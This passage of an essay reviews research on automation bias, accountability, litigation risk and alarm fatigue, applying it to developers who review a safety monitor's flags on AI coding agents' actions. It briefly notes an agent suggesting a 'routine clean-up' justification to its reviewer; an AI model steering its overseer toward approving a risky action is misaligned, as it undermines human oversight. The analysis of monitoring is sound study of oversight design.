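Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tolerate errors less from a machine than from a person, and this difference could matter more when an error would have serious consequences. Knowing a machine's error rate may be enough to put people off, even if they never see it fail. Hayes describes a study by Kaplan and colleagues (2001) in which 91 auditors relied less on a bond-rating aid when they learned how accurate its predictions were. Bizer and colleagues cite Reich and colleagues (2023), who found that people often wrongly assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes.

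This doesn't fit the German experiments perfectly. Those students never saw the algorithm fail before they chose, and they knew that the expert would fail more often. Intolerance of errors can explain their choices only if they find the thought of a machine making a terrible mistake worse than the thought of a person making one. Many people seem to feel that way about driverless cars, but it is less clear why they would feel that way about management advice.

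Another explanation is that people want to stay in charge, especially when the decision matters. Auditors also have a professional reason. Hayes notes that their code of conduct forbids them to subordinate their judgment to others, which would include a decision aid. When Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) required auditors to use a formula to decide how many items of a client's supplies to check, the auditors appear to have picked a number first and then chosen inputs that would produce it. A log of that decision would show full compliance even if the auditors had settled on the number themselves.

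People seem to rely on a machine more when they have some influence over it. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a later study (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In an experiment by Whitecotton and Butler (1998), students who chose which information went into a decision aid relied on it more, but their choices made its predictions less accurate.

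A desire for personal control can't explain the German results, though, because the students gave up the decision either way. They would have had to want a human in charge, even a stranger who does the job less well than the machine. Overriding a flag satisfies both desires, because it puts a human in charge and that human is the reviewer.

Reviewers' expertise may also make the stakes seem to affect overrides more than they do. In a second task by Arkes and colleagues, 42 students judged which baseball players had won a most-valuable-player award. Those who knew more about baseball, or thought they did, relied less on the rule they had been given. Companies tend to send their most serious cases to their most senior people, so if experts discount machines more, a company's records will show more overrides on serious cases even if nobody's behaviour changes with the stakes. Hayes's own experiment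 with 132 senior auditors suggests a limit to this effect, because the auditors' reliance on the aid depended more on how useful they thought it was than on how confident they were in themselves.

The remaining explanation is that pressure itself makes people worse at using a good aid. One way it might do this is by making them anxious. Camerer and Hogarth point out that professional basketball players sink fewer free throws in playoff games than in the regular season, apparently because they start to think about a movement that should be automatic. In an experiment by Glucksberg (1962), people who could win money solved an easy version of a puzzle faster than unpaid people (3.7 minutes against 5.0), but took longer to solve a hard version that needed insight (11.1 minutes against 7.4).

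However, stress in general probably doesn't push people away from machines. Bizer and colleagues cite an experiment by Jung and Seiter (2021) in which time pressure reduced algorithm aversion. The auditors in *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* also relied more on their aid when they felt short of time. People may welcome a recommendation when they have little time to decide.

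Effort better explains the older studies. Following a formula takes almost no work, and Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who care more about the result work harder, add their own judgment to the formula and get worse results. Nobody measured effort directly in the honours experiment, so this is an inference from the mistakes. If it is right, the harm from extra effort depends on the task. The students could study the same grades for an hour and learn nothing that the formula had missed, whereas a developer with a flagged deletion can open the cloud console and find out which database is on the volume.

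## The view that higher stakes make people check more carefully

Opening the cloud console takes the developer the same few minutes whether the flagged deletion concerns test files or the company's bookings, but checking could prevent a far larger loss when the bookings are at risk. People who respond sensibly to stakes should therefore check serious flags more carefully, which should make both needless stops and missed dangers rarer.

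Most people would say they already check more carefully when the stakes are higher. They proofread a job application more carefully than a text to a friend, and most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said much the same about riskier requests from coding agents.

Reviewers can become more cautious without checking anything, so a fall in overrides at high stakes wouldn't be enough to confirm the view. In a scenario study by Skitka, a nuclear plant's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Participants knew how reliable each source was. Shutting down always cost the company money and left some people without power. Participants shut down more often when a missed problem could release radioactivity into the surrounding community than when it carried no health risk, even if the warning came from the less reliable source.

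Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may have been the right response. Only the loss from a missed danger had grown, so participants needed less evidence to justify an override. Because they could not investigate further, the study measured how cautious they were rather than how carefully they checked.

In a similar study about an airplane, the computer's recommendation conflicted with the gauges. Participants followed whichever source was more reliable, whether a mistake could kill people or only delay the flight by an hour. Unlike the German students in the previous section, they were not reluctant to rely on an algorithm in a serious situation, perhaps because the alternative was a set of gauges and not a human expert.

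### Losing money for each mistake

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured both effort and accuracy. They asked 302 American crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

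Everyone did eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the basic scheme, a correct answer earned $0.50. The penalty scheme also took away $0.80 for each wrong answer, which raised the difference between being right and being wrong from $0.50 to $1.30. The timed scheme had no penalty but paid the $0.50 only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The penalty made people spend 40% more time on their first judgment and 10% more on considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

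Haduong and Smith also scored two skills separately. When a participant started out wrong and the AI was right, they counted how often the participant switched to the correct answer. When a participant started out right and the AI was wrong, they counted how often the participant stuck with the correct answer. The effect of the penalty depended on whether the AI's verdict came with an explanation:

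| Explanation of the AI's verdict | Rightly following the AI | Rightly resisting the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | Little change |
| Written by ChatGPT | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

With the penalty, people took longer and, in two of the three groups, became slightly worse at resisting wrong advice. The researchers had predicted that the penalty would improve people's use of the advice.

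The likely reason is that looking at a review for longer reveals very little. People who try to spot these fakes without help are right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Several participants admitted to guessing, and others looked for typos or signs of human emotion. Participants also spent most of the extra time on their first judgment, before the AI gave its verdict. A reviewer of safety flags usually skips that stage, because the case arrives with the monitor's verdict.

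The scores are noisy too. Each participant saw only four correct and four wrong verdicts per scheme, and a verdict counted toward a score only if it contradicted the participant's first answer. That leaves about two cases per person for each score. The scores also combine "fake" and "genuine" verdicts, so they can't show how people treat warnings in particular.

An earlier version of the research compared a loss of $0.80 per error with a loss of $0.10. It had 85 people in one experiment and 76 in another, where the AI's advice came with explanations. The effects were tiny, and neither experiment showed a clear one by itself. Across all 161 people, the larger loss was associated with slightly better resistance to wrong advice and no change in accuracy. The larger experiment found the opposite effect on resistance. Because this effect changed direction between two versions of the same task,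 it is weak evidence for any view.

The time limit hurt performance more than the penalty did. Participants rushed, taking about 20 seconds per review even though they had 30, and their accuracy fell slightly. One admitted to going along with the AI whenever reviews were timed. Serious flags often come with a deadline, which can cancel out the extra care that high stakes would otherwise produce. Tiredness late in a long session can have the same effect.

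In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions, and again financial incentives had no consistent effect on their performance. Workload mattered more. People who had to correct the AI's errors as well as point them out engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A developer who has to write an incident report for every flag she upholds has a similar reason to dismiss flags.

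Some support for the view comes from a study of hypothetical decisions. In 2021, Saragih and Morrison gave 218 people scenarios about taxi routes, films, restaurants, medical treatment, savings and evacuation from a bush fire. The advice came from an algorithm whose past record was equal to, better than, or far better than a human expert's. Participants rated how significant the decision was and how likely they were to take the advice. They were more willing to take it when the algorithm's record was better and when the decision was more significant. In the high-stakes scenarios, they were especially willing to follow an algorithm with a far better record.

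One would expect this if people think harder about serious decisions and so pay more attention to the record. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the same of their German students in 2023 and found the reverse. But nobody in the 2021 study had anything to lose from a bad choice, and escaping a fire differs from choosing a film in more than its stakes. Many people probably think a computer is better at finding an escape route than at guessing which film they will enjoy. The study also measured only whether people would accept the advice, so it can't show whether they would have checked it first.

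### Answering to someone

The evidence for this view is stronger when people expect to explain themselves to somebody. People often fail to check even when checking is easy, so there is plenty of room for improvement. In one of Skitka's simulated flight tasks, students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives an automated aid gave them. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right, so they could have caught each error with a glance. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task tended to follow more of the wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students).

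Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce the errors students made with an automated aid in simulated flights. They required students to justify how they had worked and how well they had done. According to Cummings, students who were held more accountable missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, followed fewer wrong directives and performed better overall. Errors fell when students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

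These results fit the view much better than the payment studies do. A student who had merely become suspicious of the aid could have avoided its wrong directives by ignoring it, but would also have lost the benefit of its correct ones. The accountable students performed better overall, which suggests that they could tell correct directives from wrong ones. They could also check a directive with little effort and get a definite answer, unlike the people judging hotel reviews.

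Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites one other study with a similar result, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In that study, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a study in which airline pilots flew simulated flights where they could miss an unannounced problem or follow a wrong automated cue. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*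 (1996).

That second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could control which pilots were held accountable but not which ones felt accountable. A conscientious pilot probably feels accountable and also double-checks the instruments, and she might check just as often without the feeling. Checking could also cause the feeling, since a pilot who has just caught an automation error may feel more responsible for the flight afterwards. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the data after their planned comparison had failed, which makes it more likely to be a coincidence.

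The lack of an effect from imposed accountability doesn't settle the question either, because airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and an experimenter's instructions may add very little. A student in a laboratory answers to nobody until the experimenter imposes accountability. If this is the explanation, accountability would help most with reviewers who don't currently expect to have to explain their decisions, such as a developer whose approvals aren't recorded.

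The evidence from students also calls for some caution. The 1996 report and another from the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), both describe less bias among people, including students, who *perceived* themselves as accountable. Sorting students by how they felt has the same weakness as sorting pilots that way. The 2000 study is better evidence because, according to Cummings, the experimenters imposed the accountability.

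Wilkins points out that the earlier experiments had a researcher present as an authority figure, whereas most people who work with automation are unsupervised. He had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both the players' and the partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

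If that is right, accountability can change what people do without changing what they report feeling, so a survey of reviewers' feelings may be a poor guide to how well they check. But the experiment was small and had eleven measures. People who think nobody is collecting data may also stop trying, so the difference could be due as much to less effort in the comparison group as to better checking in the accountable group.

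### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

A simpler method is to add a sentence about responsibility to the instructions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this by having people select job applicants from a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants got general information about the system, others read that it could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision.

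The researchers expected both special instructions to make people check more. Participants who read about errors did check more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. Checking seems to have helped, since participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants.

Skitka had found something similar in a flight task with 144 students. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Instructors told a second group that they must verify every directive, and that group followed 3.31, which wasn't a reliable improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to the directives on the screen didn't help either. A third group learned about the two errors people typically make with automated aids and how to avoid them, and followed only 2.59. Even that training didn't reduce the number of unannounced events students missed.

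Telling people that they are responsible for a decision doesn't tell them that anyone will ask them about it. It also tells a developer nothing about the flag in front of her. A warning about errors at least gives her something to look for. If she knows that agents sometimes delete more than the user asked for, she can compare the command with her own request.

### Answering for the decision or for the result

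It also matters whether the reviewer has to explain how she reached her decision, including what she looked at and what she ruled out (process accountability), or answer only for how it turned out (outcome accountability).

When most flags are false, outcomes are a poor test of care. Suppose 4.3% of a monitor's flags are real, as in the earlier example, and a careless reviewer overrides 20 flags without looking at any. There is about a 41% chance that all 20 were false, in which case a manager who sees only the incidents would find nothing wrong. A careful reviewer takes the quick look at the cloud console, which reveals 80% of real dangers, and overrides only when she finds nothing. She still has about a 16% chance of missing at least one danger in 20 flags, which would give the manager a reason to blame her.

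A manager can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one after a single flag by asking what the console showed. Asking about the process also helps the manager recognise a good decision that turned out badly. People can sue doctors and auditors over bad results, so in those professions asking about the process can reduce how much outcomes matter but can't stop them from mattering.

Process accountability also helps direct people's effort. A reviewer who must explain her method has a reason to find the relevant facts and weigh them. If she must answer only for the result and doesn't know how to improve it, she may just worry more or spend longer looking at the same information. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the penalty for wrong answers depended only on the result, and it made participants take longer without making them more accurate.

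The psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999. As Wilkins summarises it, they found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Someone who has already made up her mind can put her effort into defending the decision instead of improving it. If she doesn't know who the audience is, she also can't adopt its opinion to avoid thinking for herself. Wilkins notes that an unknown audience is hard to arrange in practice, since people at work usually know who their managers are. Lerner and Tetlock also argued that an audience interested in the process encourages careful thought more than one interested in a particular outcome.

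Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two kinds of accountability in experiments on how well people judge probabilities. Participants who expected to explain how they made their judgments did better than those who expected to answer for their accuracy. The participants worked without a machine's help, so the result applies to reviewing a monitor's flags only by analogy. The flight experiment from 2000 did involve a machine, but its students had to justify both their strategies and their results, so it can't show which requirement made them more careful.

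Process accountability works only if the reviewer can't produce a good account without doing the work. The auditors who seem to have chosen a sample size first and then found inputs to match could still have described a proper procedure. A developer whose approval form requires a reason can type "routine clean-up" without opening the console, and the agent has probably already suggested that phrase in its own message. Bluffing would be harder if the developer had to list the databases on the volume and state when someone last wrote to them.

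## The view that people choose what they can best defend

On the third view, reviewers make the choice they could most easily justify if it went wrong. A developer who types "routine clean-up" into an approval form without opening the console is similarly preparing an answer for anyone who asks later. Higher stakes matter mainly because they make it more likely that somebody will ask.

The best argument for this view is that it can explain why pressure sometimes pushes people toward a machine's advice and sometimes away from it, depending on whether they expect an accident inquiry or a boss who complains about delays. It also explains why someone might follow advice without believing it. Staw (1980) called this kind of thinking "prospective rationality", because people plan their decisions knowing they may have to defend them. Auditors are a natural group on which to test the view, since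 a court may examine their work long after they finish.

### Auditors who expect a lawsuit

*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* describes an experiment with 235 auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor reviewed a manufacturer whose customers owed it a lot of money, and had to judge how much of that money it would never collect. The manufacturer's managers had their own estimate and didn't want to change it. The auditor first proposed a correction to that estimate. Then the auditor saw the figure from a decision aid that had been right eight times out of ten, and could revise the correction.

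The experiment measured reliance as the share of the distance to the aid's figure that the auditor moved:

reliance = (final correction − first correction) / (aid's correction − first correction)

An auditor who first proposed $1 million, saw the aid's figure of $2 million and settled on $1.5 million would score 0.5.

Some auditors read that a wrong judgment could lead to a lawsuit with serious consequences. For the others, both the chance of a lawsuit and its consequences were much smaller. Average reliance was 0.66 in the first group and 0.37 in the second. A tight time limit had an even larger effect, raising reliance from 0.31 to 0.73. Giving auditors the client's figures in prose instead of tables made the task harder and raised reliance from 0.43 to 0.60.

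| | Low litigation risk | High litigation risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of time, figures in tables | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Plenty of time, figures in prose | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Little time, figures in tables | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Little time, figures in prose | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The threat of a lawsuit raised reliance in every row. The paper treats the scores only as a ranking, so 0.66 indicates more reliance than 0.37 but not how much more. It attributes Ashton's opposite result to the competition for his prize and to his aid, which it describes as only 50% reliable.

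The experiment didn't measure why these auditors relied on the aid. They may have wanted a defensible answer, but they may also have wanted the right one, and following an aid that is right 80% of the time is a sensible way to get it. The reliance score also counts moves toward a smaller correction, so a high score doesn't always mean that auditors acted on a warning.

The eight combinations of conditions also account for a surprisingly large share of the variation in reliance, about 86%, which leaves little for differences between individual auditors. Professionals who make judgment calls alone usually differ much more. The direction of the effect is plausible, but somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

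Giving auditors a decision aid with bad advice would show whether they want the right answer or one they can defend, because those who want the right answer should reject the advice. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, reported an experiment of this kind with 118 audit practitioners. The practitioners relied more on the aid when a lawsuit was likely, and also when the client's safeguards against errors were weak. When both risks were high, they relied on it still more and had less confidence in their judgments. According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract of the study, the aid's recommendation was unrealistic and the auditors appeared to defer to it anyway. Those who relied on it heavily believed this would help them defend themselves in court.

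The 2008 experiment would be the best evidence for the view if its data could be trusted. Its second author, James Hunton, resigned from Bentley University in 2012, and the university later concluded that he had fabricated data in two papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). A later Retraction Watch article counted 37 retractions and quoted the statement in the university's report that all his research there "must now be considered suspect". Neither article names the 2008 paper, and the investigators found no evidence that his co-authors knew about the fabrication. But journals have retracted papers of his from 2007 and 2010 because nobody could verify the data. Until someone else gets the same result, the 2008 experiment is very weak evidence for the view's prediction, though it illustrates that prediction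 well.

### Whether following the machine helps in court

Auditors could also be wrong about what a court would accept. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked real jurors to judge a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. When the decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who had overridden it more responsible than one who had not used an aid. They held an auditor who had followed it less responsible, even though the aid had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, following or overriding it made almost no difference to how responsible jurors held the auditor.

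Judges were less forgiving in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1995), an experiment in which American judges assessed an auditor whose decision aid had failed to find an error. They gave the auditor no credit for using the aid fully, but assigned more blame for using it incompletely. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) had given a possible reason in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*. Audit firms adopt these aids partly to have a standard they can defend in court, but anyone who sues an auditor can point to the same standard.

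Recent studies of radiologists show the same imbalance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one of them, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Compared with the version that didn't mention AI, agreeing with the AI lowered the share who sided with the patient by about six percentage points, while disagreeing raised it by almost twenty.

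Participants became more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people also have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI if they know the AI isn't perfect. If this holds for other monitors, a reviewer who overrides a flag has a much better defence when she can show that only 4.3% of the monitor's flags are correct. Few jurors would guess that figure if they were told only that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions.

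A record of independent work may also help reviewers defend themselves. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged the same brain-scan case, and in every version the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had also read it once before seeing the flag. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments asked jurors different groups of questions. The extra reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleeding both times.

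Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists. Their caution then leaves patients with anxiety, further scans and higher bills. The view predicts such caution in a reviewer who fears a lawsuit, but the experiments tested jurors' reactions, not what radiologists do.

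Two more experiments varied the machine's advice as well as the doctor's response. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient whose doctor received advice from an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

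| Who rated the doctor | Doctor accepted advice to give the standard dose | Doctor rejected it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |

All four groups thought worse of the doctor who rejected the advice. Among Americans, however, the penalty in 2023 was well under half its 2020 size. People may have grown more sceptical of AI in between, or the slightly different wording of the question may have affected their answers.

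A doctor who rejected this advice gave five times the usual dose, going against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the high dose instead, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting it. In the 2020 experiment, the doctor who ignored the AI and kept to the standard dose fared slightly worse than the one who followed it. Overriding a safety flag usually resembles the first case, because the reviewer is allowing something unusual that the monitor has flagged, such as a command that deletes a storage volume. If it goes wrong, she can't defend her decision by pointing to either the monitor or normal practice.

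Some evidence points the other way. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a 2022 conference paper, reports that jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI had carried out an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and the paper attributes it to how much jurors trusted the approach. The AI in that study replaced human work, whereas a safety monitor adds a check to it. Still, the result suggests that having relied on a computer isn't always a good defence.

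The auditors who expected an aid to help them in court were about half right. Going against advice that later proves correct makes a person look worse in nearly all of these studies. Following bad advice makes them look a little better in some of the studies and no better in others.

All of these studies also start from cases in which something went badly wrong. The jurors never judged anyone who had overridden a false flag, because nobody sues when the patient turns out to be fine. When jurors were more lenient toward people who had agreed with a machine, the machine usually had not flagged the problem. Those people had relied on the absence of a flag, which isn't the same as upholding one.

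Knowing how a case ended affects legal judgments in general. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations*, reviewed research on lawsuits against auditors and described the effect as robust. The size of the loss may also matter. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of a failed audit can change the standard of care that jurors expect from the auditor. If larger losses make jurors stricter, even a reviewer who cares only about herself has a reason to fear high stakes.

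### Blame for stopping too often

Reviewers who stop harmless things are criticized too, but by different people. Suppose a junior auditor notices something odd in a client's accounts, spends two days on it and finds an innocent explanation. She was right to look, but the audit is now over budget, the client is annoyed, and she has no finding to justify the time.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors rate a junior auditor who pursues an inquiry. They kept her conduct the same and varied only whether the inquiry found a misstatement (an error or fraud in the accounts). Supervisors rated her lower when it found nothing. They rated her higher if she had consulted them along the way, but the result still affected their ratings. According to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the effect appeared even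 when the supervisors had approved the inquiry. Auditors in the field told the researchers that they expect to be judged this way.

Maksymov, Schaefer and colleagues got the same result in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation*. They suggest that supervisors may be reacting to the extra hours, since a sceptical auditor usually goes over budget. Their attempt to remove the effect did not work.

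This is a serious problem for anyone who reviews flags from a monitor like the one in the earlier example. If only 4.3% of flags are real, reviewers who investigate every flag carefully will find nothing about 96 times in 100. A supervisor who marks them down each time would soon teach them to stop investigating.

In three experiments, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, 2021) found that rewarding auditors for a justified but fruitless inquiry could make them less sensitive to warning signs in the next task and less willing to tell their manager about serious ones. Their explanation is that auditors don't expect a reward for such an inquiry, so they treat the reward as a lucky gain and try not to lose it. Since they see investigating as the risky choice, they play safe by leaving the next warning alone. Auditors became more sceptical when a supervisor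 consistently rewarded such inquiries.

An auditor may therefore see the risk of a lawsuit as a reason to act on a warning and the annual performance review as a reason to ignore it. The review is certain to happen, while most audits never lead to a lawsuit.

### Someone to share the blame with

People can also protect themselves by involving someone else. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) had participants make medical and financial decisions and choose between a human adviser and an algorithm. Some participants read a disclaimer that removed all responsibility from the adviser. The researchers found that people share responsibility more readily with human advisers than with algorithms, and that this influences which adviser they choose.

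This view offers another explanation for why the German students preferred a consultant to a more accurate program when the company might fail. A manager can tell the board that an experienced consultant recommended the plan, and it may feel worse to say that a program did. But nobody was going to question the students afterwards, so if this was their reason, they wanted to feel less responsible rather than to avoid punishment.

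Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest another way accountability could make people rely less on an algorithm. People who have to answer for a decision examine advice more critically, so they may dwell on the mistakes that even an accurate algorithm sometimes makes. Since people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for imperfections, the algorithm's good record would then do less to increase their reliance on it.

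Both ideas seem to conflict with the evidence that auditors lean on decision aids when they fear a lawsuit, possibly because an auditor's firm has usually chosen and approved the aid, so following it means following the firm. A developer who overrides a monitor's flag has no such protection from blame. He may look for a colleague who agrees with him, or escalate the case to a more senior reviewer. Either would spread the blame, even if the colleague knows less about the storage volume than he does.

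### Blame in the threshold

The override threshold compares the losses to everyone affected. A reviewer who cares only about blame would use the same formula with different quantities. Let M be the blame she expects for a missed danger and N the blame she expects for a needless stop. With M in place of L and N in place of C, she overrides when

p < N/(N + M)

If her manager is equally angry about a missed danger and a needless stop, the reviewer upholds a flag only when the chance of real danger is above 50%. She then overrides an ordinary flag, which has a 4.3% chance of being real, and even one that looks worrying after a quick check of the cloud console, which has a 42% chance. If a missed danger brings 100 times as much blame as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and she upholds every ordinary flag.

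| Blame for a missed danger, compared with a needless stop | Override threshold | What she does with an ordinary flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Overrides |
| 10 times | 9.1% | Overrides |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Overrides |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Upholds |

The entries in this table don't depend on how much damage the agent could do. A reviewer who thinks only about blame makes the same decisions even if the possible loss grows tenfold, as long as her manager's reactions stay the same.

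Most people care about both blame and the company's losses. Suppose a reviewer considers the blame for either mistake as bad as losing $500, and counts each dollar the company loses as one cent. When a needless stop costs the company $500 and a missed danger costs $5,000, her threshold is 505/1,055, or 48%. If a missed danger costs $50,000, her threshold falls to 505/1,505, or 34%, while the best threshold for the company falls from 9.1% to 1%. At 34%, she still overrides every ordinary flag. If the larger loss would also bring an inquiry, and she considers the resulting blame as bad as losing $50,000, her threshold drops to about 1% and she upholds every ordinary flag.

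Setting the two thresholds equal shows how a company could avoid this conflict:

N/(N + M) = C/(C + L), which holds when M/N = L/C

The blame for a missed danger should exceed the blame for a needless stop by the same factor as the losses do. If a missed danger costs $5,000 and a needless stop costs $500, the right ratio is ten to one. If a company made it a hundred to one, reviewers would uphold every flag, which would cost more than twice as much as overriding every flag. Equal blame is a worse mistake when a missed danger costs $50,000, because reviewers would then override every flag, at about four and a half times the cost of upholding every flag.

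M and N also depend on whether mistakes are traced to the reviewer. Suppose an inquiry would be 100 times as unpleasant as a complaint about a delay. Every delay brings a complaint, but investigators trace only one missed danger in five to the reviewer who approved it. The effective ratio is then 20 to one and the threshold is 4.8%, so she overrides an ordinary flag. If the company starts keeping a reliable log of approvals, the ratio returns to 100 to one and she upholds the same flag, although neither the monitor nor the danger has changed.

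A documented check makes an honest override easier to defend. Under the 100-to-one ratio, a flag that has passed the quick look is only just below the threshold (0.94% against 0.99%), so a nervous reviewer might uphold it anyway. In the brain-scan experiment, the radiologist's extra reading cut the share of jurors who sided against him by about 29%. If a record of the quick look reduced the blame for a missed danger by as much, the ratio would fall to about 71 to one and the threshold would rise to 1.4%. A reviewer who had taken the quick look could then override the flag with some margin.

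## The view that too many weak flags matter more than stakes

A developer who gets forty flags a day, nearly all of them false, has less time to check each one and less reason to expect a real problem. On the fourth view, this affects her decisions more than the size of the possible loss or the questions her manager might ask. She learns from ordinary flags that the monitor is usually wrong, and she expects the same of the flag on the live database, which looks like all the others.

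### Responding as often as the alarm is right

The oldest evidence comes from laboratory alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate that alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

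Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A student who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. A student who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time, counting both the true alarms she responds to (1/4 × 1/4) and the false ones she ignores (3/4 × 3/4).

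| Share of alarms that are true | Correct decisions from matching | Correct decisions from the best fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 82% | 90% (ignore all) |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% (ignore all) |
| 50% | 50% | 50% (either) |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% (respond to all) |

Matching can cost far more when the two mistakes have unequal costs. In the earlier example, 90 of a month's 2,088 flags are real. A reviewer who matches upholds about 90 flags, but if she picks them at random, only about four are real. With a needless stop at $500 and a missed danger at $5,000, her mistakes cost about $474,000, slightly more than the $450,000 cost of overriding every flag. If a missed danger costs $50,000, matching costs about $4.3 million, while upholding every flag would cost $999,000. Her losses grow about ninefold, but she still upholds the same number of flags because her response rate depends only on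 how accurate they are.

(A reviewer who upholds 4.3% of flags isn't necessarily matching. She may have checked them all and found the 90 real ones, in which case she has made no mistakes.)

Probability matching occurs in many other settings. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward, and cites research that treats it as an instinctive response.

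Averages can exaggerate how often people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are correct, though. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which a detector flagged containers as faulty. In every condition, it caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to almost all of them when at least 70% were.

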